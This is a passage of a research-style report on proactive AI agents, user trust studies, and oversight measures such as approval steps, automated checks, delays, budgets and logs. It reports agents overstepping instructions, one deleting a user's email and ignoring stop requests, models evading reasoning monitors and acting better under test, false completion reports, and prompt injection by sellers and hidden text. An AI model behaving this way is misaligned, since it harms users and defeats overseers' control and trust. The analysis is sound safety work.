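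Good behavior in conversation doesn't reliably carry over to agent work either. OpenAI's simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But serious misbehavior became more common in agent work, which testing the model only as a chatbot would have missed.

Telling an agent to be proactive may make it overstep as well as offer more suggestions. Instructions that encouraged initiative or persistence made both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to go too far. A safer prompt would specify which kinds of help to offer and at what depth, rather than encourage initiative in general.

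### What simulated users and AI judges miss

Nathani and colleagues checked that their ranking of assistants stayed the same when a different model played the user. They acknowledge that their simulated user never gets tired, has no moods and has nothing else to do. It also has no particular personality, whereas some real people accept almost any offer and others refuse a good one because it came at a bad time. Because the simulated user doesn't tire of repeated offers, PARE probably underestimates how much an eager agent would annoy people.

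In Proactivity-Gym, a fixed program decides whether the simulated user approves a request, and a language model only puts the decision into words. This stops the simulated user from granting permission by accident and makes results easier to compare. But it also makes the simulated user more consistent than a real person, who may approve something without reading it, forget a rule they set, or object to something they allowed the day before.

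A more serious weakness of AI judges is that their trust ratings followed the quality of the work (a correlation of 0.70) far more closely than the match in depth (0.23). They gave Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5 for trust, although it matched the user's wishes only about half the time. In contrast, Oh and colleagues surveyed 30 people, whose trust fell sharply after a single step of the wrong depth. Training an agent on such judges' ratings would mostly teach it to do good work and would put little pressure on it to ask first.

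The two judges also disagreed about how complete and usable the agents' work was, with one giving an average score of 0.35 and the other 0.18. But they ranked the combinations almost identically, so the order of models in Proactivity-Gym is much more trustworthy than any single score. On scheduling they gave the same verdict in 90% of runs, but because both failed nearly every run, they would have agreed about 82% of the time even if they had handed out passes at random at the same rates.

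OpenAI's method avoids some of these problems by starting from real work. Another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 42% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But the monitor looks for misbehavior largely by reading the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that this catches a model only if its reasoning looks guilty, and that relying on it could favor models that hide their misbehavior or are unaware of it. According to its card, GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and it also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look more restrained in a benchmark than it is at work.

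Small tests can also miss rare disasters. Proactivity-Gym runs each combination 90 times. Even if an agent took no catastrophic action in all 90 runs, its true rate of catastrophe could still be as high as about 3.3% per run. Each run covers 7 to 10 days, so at that rate each user would face about one catastrophe every seven to ten months. Harms as rare as a deleted home directory are therefore likely to show up only after release, when thousands of people are using the agent.

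## How people respond to unrequested help and what agents can learn from it

The AI judges in Proactivity-Gym gave high trust ratings to agents that did good work, even when those agents ignored how far the user wanted them to go. In a study by Oh and colleagues, 30 people judged similar situations and were much less forgiving. The participants, 24 students and 6 professionals, all used language models at least four days a week. They read 14 scenarios and judged the agent as if they were its user.

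### Trust after a step at the wrong depth

In one scenario, the user takes a language class and tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports this afterward. The session covers the right material and doesn't conflict with anything. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

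Across four such week-long stories, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when a step at the wrong depth followed one at the right depth, and rose by 1.27 when the agent went back to doing as it was told. When the agent made a mistake only on day 4, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though participants rated the agent's last step 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness. One participant wrote that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior."

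Oh and colleagues conclude that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. The 1-to-5 rating scale may explain part of the difference. Someone at 4.43 can lose 3.43 points, but after an average fall to about 2.57, they can gain only 2.43. The fall and the recovery each cover slightly more than half of the available range. Trust still ended a full point lower than it began. The story stopped after one good step, so it is unknown how many more would have been needed to restore trust.

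Doing too little also lowered trust. One participant stopped trusting an agent that asked for approval twice more after its user had told it not to. But people minded needless questions less than unapproved actions, and most would put up with them to get better work. When they had to choose between complete work at the wrong depth and incomplete work at the right depth, 68% chose the incomplete work if the user had required approval, but only 15% did if the user had delegated the job.

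### Help now or help overnight

Participants in the study would accept correct help that competed with their current work in 26.7% of cases, but they would use overnight work that needed correction in 97.8%. The gap is real, but the two percentages measure different things.

The immediate help would have harmed the user. In one scenario, the user has to finish a job application that evening, which needs 8 of the 10 points left in their AI allowance. The agent offers to spend 6 points on a write-up for the next application, which would leave too few to finish the current one. Refusing that offer is weak evidence of how people respond to help during work in general. The 97.8% figure comes from asking participants whether they would use a flawed overnight draft or make the material themselves. When they compared the same work done immediately or overnight, acceptance was about 68 percentage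 points higher for the overnight version, at roughly 94%.

Another question isolates the preference for an undisturbed evening much better. When immediate help threatened no deadline, used nothing the user needed and took ten minutes to review, 64% of respondents still preferred to have the work done overnight. The rest wanted it sooner, and one explained that if an agent goes wrong while its user is asleep, nobody can correct it midway.

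Participants read about unwanted actions, such as a calendar entry, but didn't have to deal with them. They were also judging for an imagined user whose rules they had just read. They chose the agent that followed those rules 91% of the time when they personally disagreed with the rules and 86% of the time when they agreed. So the scenarios show that people notice when an agent breaks an instruction and think less of the agent even if no harm results. They can't show how irritating the tenth offer of the day is, or whether people who say they would correct a draft in the morning would actually do so.

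### People using working assistants

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, had 65 students write Python code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made unprompted suggestions. The suggestions appeared in the chat panel as one-line summaries that students could open. The basic version waited until the student had been idle for five seconds, left at least 20 seconds between offers, and showed three suggestions at a time. A second version could also preview the change in the student's own code. A third left only five seconds between offers and showed five suggestions at a time.

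Students passed 12% to 18% more tests with suggestions than without. The versions differed much more in how well students liked them. Among the students who tried each version, 90% preferred the basic one to ordinary chat, 80% preferred the one that let them preview changes, and only 47% preferred the one with frequent offers. Students called this last version distracting and annoying, although it raised their scores about as much as the version with previews.

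The gain may not come entirely from initiative, because the proactive assistant could see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant couldn't. Some students said they liked the proactive assistant because it knew what they were working on. An assistant that could see the code but responded only when asked might have produced part of the gain.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers finished tasks no faster when an AI assistant took the initiative. Eighteen programmers each did three tasks, one with an assistant that only responded, one with an assistant that also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative, and one with an assistant that did the same but showed its position with a cursor. Tasks took about 17 minutes with all three. The programmers needed less time to read and use each response when the assistant took the initiative,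 about 19 seconds instead of 35. But they rated its disruptiveness at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for the assistant that only responded. The rating was 3.8 with the cursor, but that reduction could be due to chance.

The assistants in this experiment took the initiative 398 times. The programmers used 53% of these interventions and ignored or missed 35%. The other 12% were disruptive, meaning that the programmer stopped to deal with the intervention, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it. Most programmers welcomed help after running a program, when there was an error to discuss, but two objected that the help might introduce more errors.

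Chen and colleagues treated a pause in typing as a chance to offer help, but the programmers Pu and colleagues studied said they were often thinking hard when they stopped typing. They wanted to try to solve the problem themselves before anyone offered to help.

Data from writers support the programmers. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor to use for a week on writing of their own choice. Each person set up AI helpers, such as one that looks for claims without evidence, and described when each should step in. A helper announced itself with a small tag beside the text, which faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing. This is how the writers responded to 1,100 offers:

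| What the writer had just done | Offers | Ignored | Opened for ideas | Had the AI write or edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| Finished a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected some text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

The writers ignored 58% of the offers, yet rated the helpers 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timing. An agent can be wrong more often when the user can dismiss its offer at a glance than when it edits the user's work. Chen and colleagues' students may also have tolerated offers during pauses because those offers were only one line long. However, the writers had designed their own helpers and had no other assistant to compare them with, so their ratings may be generous.

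In a 2024 experiment with a voice assistant, people wanted it to ask before acting, even when it had guessed correctly what they wanted. Six people each spent about two and a half hours in a flat where the assistant could control a smart speaker, lights and a television. Unknown to them, another participant was watching through cameras and typing everything the assistant said. When one user was playing the guitar over background music, the assistant offered to turn the music down. He said this was exactly what he wanted, but not without his agreement. The assistant spoke up unprompted about 30 times per session and nobody reported feeling annoyed, though people trying a new device for an afternoon are probably more patient than they would be after a month.

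*ProAgent* (2025), which tested a proactive assistant on 20 people in daily life, reports a complaint that seems to conflict with this finding. Participants found some of the competing systems less useful because those systems often asked whether the user needed help instead of giving the information. The findings may differ because some help is easier to ignore. A user can ignore a line of information, so asking permission to show it only adds a step, but a user who didn't want the music turned down would have to turn it back up.

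Nine in ten participants in *ProAgent* had never used a proactive assistant, so their answers are first impressions. Unfamiliarity put off some of the students in Chen and colleagues' study. The writers' satisfaction rose by about a third of a point with each session. Other people may enjoy the novelty at first and tire of it later.

### What an agent can learn from a response

An agent can learn from its user by recording each situation, what it offered and how the user responded. If it has offered to draft replies to ten client emails and the user has accepted three of those offers, it can estimate about a 30% chance that the user will accept the next one. A more sophisticated system bases its estimate on many features of the situation at once.

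Declining an offer of help doesn't necessarily mean that a user wants fewer offers. In the smart flat, one user declined an offer to turn off a television she wasn't watching, but she told the researchers afterwards that she wanted the assistant to keep making such offers. All six users said that a refusal meant only that they didn't need the help at that moment. An agent that lowered its estimate of how much a user wants this kind of help after every refusal would gradually stop making offers the user liked.

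A refusal also doesn't show what was wrong with the offer. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides people's preferences about unrequested help into five categories: timing, subject matter, how much the assistant does alone, how it phrases things, and how it adapts to different places. Someone who turns down an offer to reorder printer ink at 11 p.m. may object to the hour, the purchase or the chatty tone. An agent that guesses wrong might stop mentioning ink altogether when it only needed to wait until morning.

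Xuan and colleagues give the assistant a good starting point so that it needs less feedback from each person. They simulated a week in the lives of 1,000 invented people and trained a model on how those people expressed preferences in the five categories. The assistant then adapts to its user by activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals towards a preference, such as asking before acting, without retraining the model. It can do this on the user's own device from simple feedback. In a test with 34 people, participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted over several sessions. However, the quality of the starting point is limited by how realistic the simulated people are.

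People also give little deliberate feedback. Chen and colleagues' assistant had buttons for accepting and deleting suggestions, which some students found distracting. The students accepted 69 suggestions and rejected 6, barely one click per student. An agent that learned only from those clicks would estimate that 92% of its suggestions were welcome, even though fewer than half of the students who got frequent suggestions preferred them to ordinary chat. The most annoyed users may stop responding.

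### Why silence teaches the agent nothing

Even an agent that interpreted every response correctly would get feedback on only half of its decisions:

| | User wanted help | User didn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent made an offer** | The user probably accepts | The user refuses or ignores it |
| **Agent stayed silent** | No response | No response |

When an agent stays silent, it can't tell whether it missed a need or was right not to interrupt. This makes it harder for the agent to correct an underestimate of how often a user wants help than an overestimate. Suppose it makes an offer only if it thinks the user is at least 30% likely to want it. If it believes that a user wants help with invoices 60% of the time and the truth is 20%, it will make offers, be refused and lower its estimate. If it believes 20% and the truth is 60%, it will make no offers and so get no evidence that its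 estimate is too low.

Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose the agent permanently stops offering a kind of help if the user refuses it the first three times. If the user wants that help 60% of the time, there is still a 6.4% chance of three refusals in a row. With 100 such kinds of help, the agent would abandon about six. This would look like progress in the agent's records, because its share of accepted offers would rise as it dropped the kinds of help that had gone badly.

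An agent that stays silent can sometimes get evidence later about whether it should have spoken up. If it doesn't mention an invoice and the user sends one an hour later, the invoice evidently mattered, although the user may have preferred to handle it alone. If the user forgets the invoice altogether, the agent's silence has done more harm, but the agent has less evidence that it should have said something.

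Zhang and colleagues learned about missed opportunities only by interviewing people, because the editor's log recorded 1,100 offers and the response to each, but not the moments when someone wanted an offer and got none. One writer recalled thinking, when a helper stayed silent, "Oh, come on. That was a good time for one to like pop in."

### Why acceptance is a poor goal

If developers reward an agent for the share of its offers that users accept, it will learn to offer help when users are likely to accept, even if the help saves them little. Suppose one agent offers to open the calendar whenever its user is already reaching for it. Users accept 95% of these offers, and each saves five seconds. Another agent warns of scheduling conflicts that its user has overlooked. Users accept 30% of its warnings, but each accepted one saves an hour, and each rejected one wastes a minute. Rewarding acceptance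 would favor the first agent, even though over 100 offers it saves about eight minutes and the second saves nearly 29 hours.

The writing experiment shows a milder version of this. Writers were most likely to let the AI write after they had selected some text, which was the closest of the three triggers to a request. They ignored most offers made after a pause, when the AI had to guess more. Rewarding an agent for accepted offers would shift it towards offers that involve hardly any initiative. As Chen and colleagues point out, this reward would also undervalue suggestions that help even when people don't accept them. For example, a programmer may reject the proposed code but fix the bug that the suggestion revealed.

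Counting how much people interact with an agent is an even worse measure of success. Students who got frequent suggestions opened 9.5 of them per task, compared with 6.4 in the basic version, but copied only 2.1 instead of 3.1, though these differences could be due to chance. A developer who measured success by clicks would have chosen the version that most students disliked. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, that engagement alone is not an adequate measure of success, and that researchers should study the cumulative effect of many interventions on people's learning, independence and wellbeing.

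Some help is welcome but still leaves people worse off in ways they notice only later. An agent that counts acceptances would record such help as a success. Half of the programmers in Pu and colleagues' study came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they reviewed it. One said he could feel himself paying less attention to the code. Several participants in Zhang and colleagues' study worried that they would rely too much on a button that offered to write for them.

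### Randomizing whether to prompt

Researchers who design health apps have a method that avoids both problems, the micro-randomized trial. Klasnja and colleagues proposed it because theories of behavior rarely specify the best moment for a prompt. At each decision opportunity, the app randomly decides whether to send a prompt, then measures what the person does next. The trial may randomize the same person hundreds of times, instead of once as in an ordinary trial.

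*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) describes a six-week trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, with 44 adults. Each participant wore an activity tracker and chose five times of day when suggestions could arrive, so the app had up to 210 opportunities per person to decide whether to send one. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyzes the data, the chosen times were about two and a half hours apart.

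1. The app checked whether the person was available. If they were already walking, for example, it sent nothing.
2. It decided at random whether to send a suggestion and, if so, whether to suggest a walk or a way to break up a period of sitting. It tailored the suggestion to the person's circumstances.
3. The tracker counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes, whether or not the app had sent anything.
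4. The researchers compared the step counts after suggestions with those after silence.

The third step provides feedback that an ordinary agent lacks, because the tracker keeps counting when the app sends nothing. Choosing at random whether to send a suggestion makes it fair to compare the steps people take with and without one. Suppose people take 400 steps in half an hour when they are free and 100 when they are busy, both situations are equally common, and suggestions have no effect. If an app sends suggestions at 80% of the free moments and 20% of the busy ones, people will average 340 steps after a suggestion and 160 when the app sends nothing. The suggestions will seem to add 180 steps, but only because the app sent more of them when people were free and would have walked more anyway.

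The app can send suggestions more often in some situations than in others, as long as it chooses at random and records the odds. In this example, a suggestion had a 20% chance of being sent at a busy moment and an 80% chance at a free one, so the analysis gives each busy-moment suggestion four times as much weight. Both averages are then 250 steps, and the false effect disappears. *MRT for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes the full method, called weighted and centered least squares, which also protects the estimate against errors in predicting how much people would have walked without a suggestion.

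In the trial, a suggestion added an average of 35 steps to the roughly 253 that people would otherwise have taken in half an hour, a 14% gain that chance could just about explain. The effect was larger at the start, when a suggestion added 167 steps, or 66%, and it shrank over the following weeks. Suggestions to take a walk added an average of 59 steps each over the whole trial, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

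The average effect was only 35 steps, so it must have been very small for much of the six weeks. A test of only a few days would have made HeartSteps look several times more effective than it was, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that last an afternoon or a week. The trial doesn't show why the effect declined, but people may have grown tired of the suggestions or stopped noticing them. In a trial of *daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* among students, the messages may have added about 700 steps, though the evidence was weak, and their benefit also decreased with time.

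A prompt that works in the first week may not work in the sixth, so one experiment before release isn't enough. HeartSteps II, described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, was designed to keep randomizing its suggestions for a year. An agent that did this could keep checking which of its offers still had any effect and drop the rest.

### Why general assistants have no step count

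An always-on agent could copy part of this method. When it is unsure whether a suggestion is worthwhile, it could make the suggestion half the time, at random, and stay silent otherwise. This would also let it test its belief that the user doesn't want help with invoices, which it would never test if it always stayed silent. It should randomize only between making a suggestion and staying silent, because a random payment or email could do serious harm. It should also exclude urgent warnings, which users wouldn't want withheld for an experiment. Participants in HeartSteps had signed up for a trial, and users of a commercial agent should also be able to choose whether to take part.

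One user provides very little data. Suppose a kind of suggestion raises the share of tasks finished on time from 50% to 60%. The agent would need about 770 decision opportunities to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At five a day, this takes five months, by which time the user may have changed jobs. A company could pool data from thousands of users, but it would learn what helps the average person, and people differ widely in how much unrequested help they want.

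A more basic problem is what to measure. HeartSteps has a single purpose, and a tracker can automatically measure progress towards it within half an hour, using the same unit for every prompt. In one morning, a general assistant may propose a lunch date, flag an unpaid invoice and draft a research paper summary. The benefits come in different units, some take weeks to appear, and the benefit of a good warning may be that nothing happens. Developers therefore have no sound reward for training an agent's timing. The benchmark An proposes doesn't supply one yet, because its scores have come from a program using prepared labels, without any users taking part.

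Developers could combine several imperfect measures. They could check whether the user had kept or undone the agent's work a week later, and whether the task was finished on time. The agent could also ask at random moments, including when it has been silent, whether the user would have liked help in the past hour. The answers would directly reveal missed opportunities, but the question is an interruption, so the agent could ask it only rarely.

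Randomization doesn't help developers choose which outcome to measure. If a company chooses weekly use of its product, a micro-randomized trial will accurately identify the prompts that bring people back, whether or not those prompts help them.

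## Oversight when no approval step exists

An approval step requires a person to say yes before an action takes effect, so it can prevent mistakes. Feedback can teach an agent only after it has acted.

Suppose an always-on agent finds a roofer's quote for $4,800 in its user's inbox at two in the morning. The offer expires at noon, and the user told a friend last week that the roof needs fixing soon. Without being asked, the agent writes an email accepting the quote and proposing that work start on Monday. It doesn't know that the user hired another roofer by phone the previous afternoon.

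An approval step stops bad actions, gives the agent information and makes a person responsible. If the agent has to ask before sending the email, the user says no and nothing goes wrong. The user will probably mention the other roofer too, so the agent learns to leave the remaining quotes alone. If the user says yes, they have made the decision and have to answer for it.

### What a reviewer is worth

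*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model of a robot and a person to calculate the value of stopping bad actions. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. The model assumes that the robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure how good its plan is, while the person knows.

Suppose an action has a 95% chance of being good and gaining 1, and a 5% chance of being bad and losing 10. Acting alone is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average. A perfect reviewer approves every good action and stops every bad one, so deferring is worth 0.95. If the reviewer misses half of the bad actions, deferring is worth 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

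Reviewers can also reject good actions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a formula that covers both kinds of error:

value of deferring = q × a × G − (1 − q) × m × L

Here q is the chance that the action is good, a is the share of good actions the reviewer approves, and m is the share of bad actions the reviewer approves. G is the gain from a good action and L is the loss from a bad one. In the example, a reviewer who approves half the bad actions and rejects more than about 26% of the good ones is worse than no reviewer.

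Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect reviewer is never worse than acting or doing nothing, because such a reviewer overrides the robot only when it would have chosen wrongly. The proof assumes that the reviewer knows how good the action is and always chooses correctly. It also assumes that asking has no downside, that the reviewer answers at once, and that there is only one decision to make. Most of these assumptions fail when an agent sends an approval request to someone's phone.

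Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the objection that some people shouldn't have the final say. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the passenger an off switch would be irresponsible. They model an imperfect person as someone who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues give a formula that doesn't require this assumption or the assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, both of which they consider unrealistic.

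A more practical objection is that the robot decides whether to defer, and its own confidence determines how useful a review seems. If it estimates a 99.9% chance that the action is good, a perfect reviewer appears to add only 0.01 in expected value. If the true figure is 95%, the reviewer adds 0.50. If asking reduces expected value by 0.05, the overconfident robot would skip a review whose benefit is ten times that reduction. This is a strong reason for software outside the agent to decide which actions need approval.

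Designers could make the robot less certain so that it defers more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their model, the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide alone.

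### Why people stop reading the requests

Approval protects the user only if someone reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

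To find out whether people were reading permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

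An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. These are the results in terms of the earlier example, assuming that every reviewer approves all good actions and that reviewing costs nothing:

| Reviewer | Bad actions stopped | Average value of an action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.45 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 0.48 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 0.52 |
| Reviewer who misses half | 50% | 0.70 |
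| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 0.90 |
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0.95 |

The testers approved 86% of bad actions, because people who approve out of habit do so whatever the stakes. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, even the most error-prone person does no worse than a coin flip, approving at most half of bad actions.

Anthropic published these results to justify removing most approval requests from its product, so they deserve some caution. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, although they knew someone was evaluating them. People who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

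Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users had stopped approving actions one by one. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. For 43% of users, the rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything, so a rule that looked narrow gave the agent nearly unlimited freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

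In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code proceed automatically throughout about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the rise in interruptions, saying these users "don't intervene much more often."

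Watching an always-on agent works poorly because nobody is there overnight to interrupt it or answer an approval request. Anthropic's guide for developers defines such an agent partly by its ability to act "without direct supervision". OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, needs the user's input for some tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart. In other cases, it can go ahead if the user doesn't respond, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

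Companies have therefore begun to remove the approval step. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. OpenAI offers a similar feature in Codex and argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an agent's autonomy can be "a deliberate design decision" by its developers, however capable the agent is.

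An agent can also make fewer requests by asking about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Some of that gap must come from plans being easier to disagree with, but the gap also suggests that people still read requests that are worth thinking about. An always-on agent could present one plan each morning, including which roofers it wants to contact and what it may promise them.

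### What can stop the email before it leaves

One substitute for approval is to **set limits in advance**, which the permission settings in most of these products allow. OpenAI counts sending an email as a sensitive step for the workspace agents it offers companies. A rule against accepting offers would have stopped the agent's email to the roofer, but a rule against writing to strangers would not have, because the user had already corresponded with the roofer.

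Few people will think of every rule they need. Wu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that permissions are indispensable but that conventional ones don't suit agents. They studied what influences people's permission decisions to automate them. This could save users many requests, but predicting that a user would say yes does not authorize the agent to act.

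Limits also have to stay in force for as long as the agent runs. Willison (2026) reproduces Summer Yue's account of telling an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation. That removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting her email. A limit enforced outside the model would have stayed in force when the conversation was condensed.

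An automated review can check the email at any hour. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. Because there were only 52 of these, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

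Judging consent is even harder when the agent takes initiative. Anthropic's check treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This rule makes sense for a coding agent with a task to finish, but it would block every unrequested email if applied strictly to an always-on agent. A more lenient check must determine whether "the roof needs fixing soon" permits the agent to hire someone. Even a very good check would miss a phone call that left no trace in the user's accounts.

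**Delaying the effect** gives the user a chance to supply that missing fact. The agent could hold the email until eleven and show the user a cancel button at breakfast. Unlike with an approval request, the email goes out if the user does nothing, so the user must have agreed to this arrangement in advance. If the user sees 80% of held emails in time and recognizes half of the bad ones among those, the delay stops 40% of all bad emails. In the earlier example, this raises the value of an action from 0.45 to 0.65.

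A delay does little harm when a reply can wait until morning, but it can make the agent miss an offer that expires at three. It also stops being effective when the agent holds too many messages, because someone who finds 40 pending emails at breakfast will probably treat them the way the testers treated permission requests.

**Budgets** limit how much harm an agent can do before someone looks. A spending limit of $200 a day probably wouldn't stop the roofer's email, because sending it costs nothing and the $4,800 bill comes later. The software would have to count promises to pay as spending. A limit on the number of actions works better when an agent repeats the same action. Yue's agent was working through her inbox deleting emails. With a limit of 20 deletions an hour, she would have lost at most 20 emails in the first hour.

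A budget can also cover failed attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the automated check has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. An agent that is blocked repeatedly may be misunderstanding the task or looking for a way around its limits, and either is a good reason to involve a person.

### What can help after it has gone

**Undo** does little once the agent has emailed the roofer. By the time the agent apologizes, the roofer may have ordered materials and turned down another customer.

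A morning **report** would tell the user that the agent had accepted the quote. The user could then call the roofer before work started, and the only harm might be an awkward conversation. This works only if the report is accurate and the user reads it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents fail, some agents reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't. In one kind of false report, an agent said it had deleted confidential information that people could still access.

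A log from the email service is less likely to be wrong than the agent's own report, because it records every message whether or not the agent mentions it. But logs are long and dull. A useful compromise is to have ordinary software turn them into a short daily list of every message, payment, booking and shared file that left the user's accounts.

A **stop control** only helps while the work is still going on and someone is awake to use it. It can't recall an email that has already been sent. In Yue's case, a person was watching and repeatedly asked the agent to stop, but it carried on. A message asking an agent to stop is just more text for the model to interpret. A real stop control ends the program and cuts off its access to accounts, however the model responds to the message.

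Several of these measures together are much stronger than any one of them. If advance limits stop half of the bad actions, an automated review stops 80% of the rest, and a delay stops 40% of what remains, 6% get through. That calculation assumes that the measures fail independently, which they often don't. The limits and the review would both miss the roofer's email because neither takes the phone call into account.

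OpenAI uses such a combination for the persistent agents it runs itself. It confines them to a sandbox, reviews their actions automatically, gives each one its own identity and records what it does. Such measures substitute fairly well for the protection an approval step provides, but less well for the information the user could give the agent at that step. Only the delay and the report give the user a chance to tell the agent about the other roofer.

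### Small actions that add up

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from many of them together. Suppose the user lets the agent spend up to $50 per purchase without asking. If it makes one reasonable $50 purchase a day, it spends about $1,500 a month, and a reviewer who would approve every purchase might still object to the total.

Some cumulative effects of an agent's actions are harder to track than spending. An agent might answer a few of its user's personal messages each week, politely and accurately, and save time with each one. After six months, some of the user's friends may be corresponding mostly with the agent, although no single reply caused this and the user never chose it.

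The model's developer may not notice either. Anthropic can study individual actions by agents that its customers build, but it has no reliable way to link those actions into a sequence. It found that only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that took 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, so the rate for a personal assistant could be quite different.

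Monthly as well as daily budgets help limit spending and messages. To notice gradual changes, the user needs to compare the present with the past. Once a month, an agent could show the user how many people it had written to, what it had committed the user to and which permissions it had gained, alongside the same information from three months earlier. This would interrupt the user only once a month, and the review covers enough to justify the interruption.

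Small actions also add up across users. If 1,000 homeowners' agents each ask ten roofers for a quote, the roofers receive 10,000 requests for 1,000 jobs. At half an hour per quote, they spend 4,500 hours on quotes that don't lead to a job. Each agent acted sensibly for its own user, so no limit or review on a single account would prevent this.

### People who never agreed, and people with their own aims

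The roofer never agreed to deal with an agent, and an approval step wouldn't necessarily have protected them. In the off-switch game, the robot and the person both care only about what is good for that person. A user who approves ten requests for quotes may gain from them while the roofers lose. *Agents of Chaos* reports more serious harm to others, such as agents passing libelous claims to one another.

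Recipients can protect themselves better if they know they are dealing with an agent and can reach the person behind it. ChatGPT agent digitally signs its requests to websites, as the AI Agent Index notes, so a site can recognize it and decide how to respond. A roofer reading an email gets no such signal unless the agent identifies itself in the text. An agent that takes initiative should also stop writing to anyone who asks, even if its user wants it to continue.

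Other people can also try to use the agent against its user. *Agents of Chaos* found agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners. Instructions hidden in an email or a web page can have the same effect, and an always-on agent reads a lot that its user has never seen.

Approval is a weaker defense here than it seems, because someone else may have shaped the proposal the user is approving. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a seller's content could steer a proactive agent into recommending the seller's product. Simulated users then authorized that choice 34 to 77 percentage points more often on average, depending on the test environment. Real users may be harder or easier to persuade.

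Automated defenses have improved against cruder attacks that try to make an agent leak data or send money. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such situations ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check on, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's version. OpenAI has since updated its check. Because the test repeated the same 72 situations, a check that stopped every attempt could still fail in up to about 4% of new ones.

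### What the law requires

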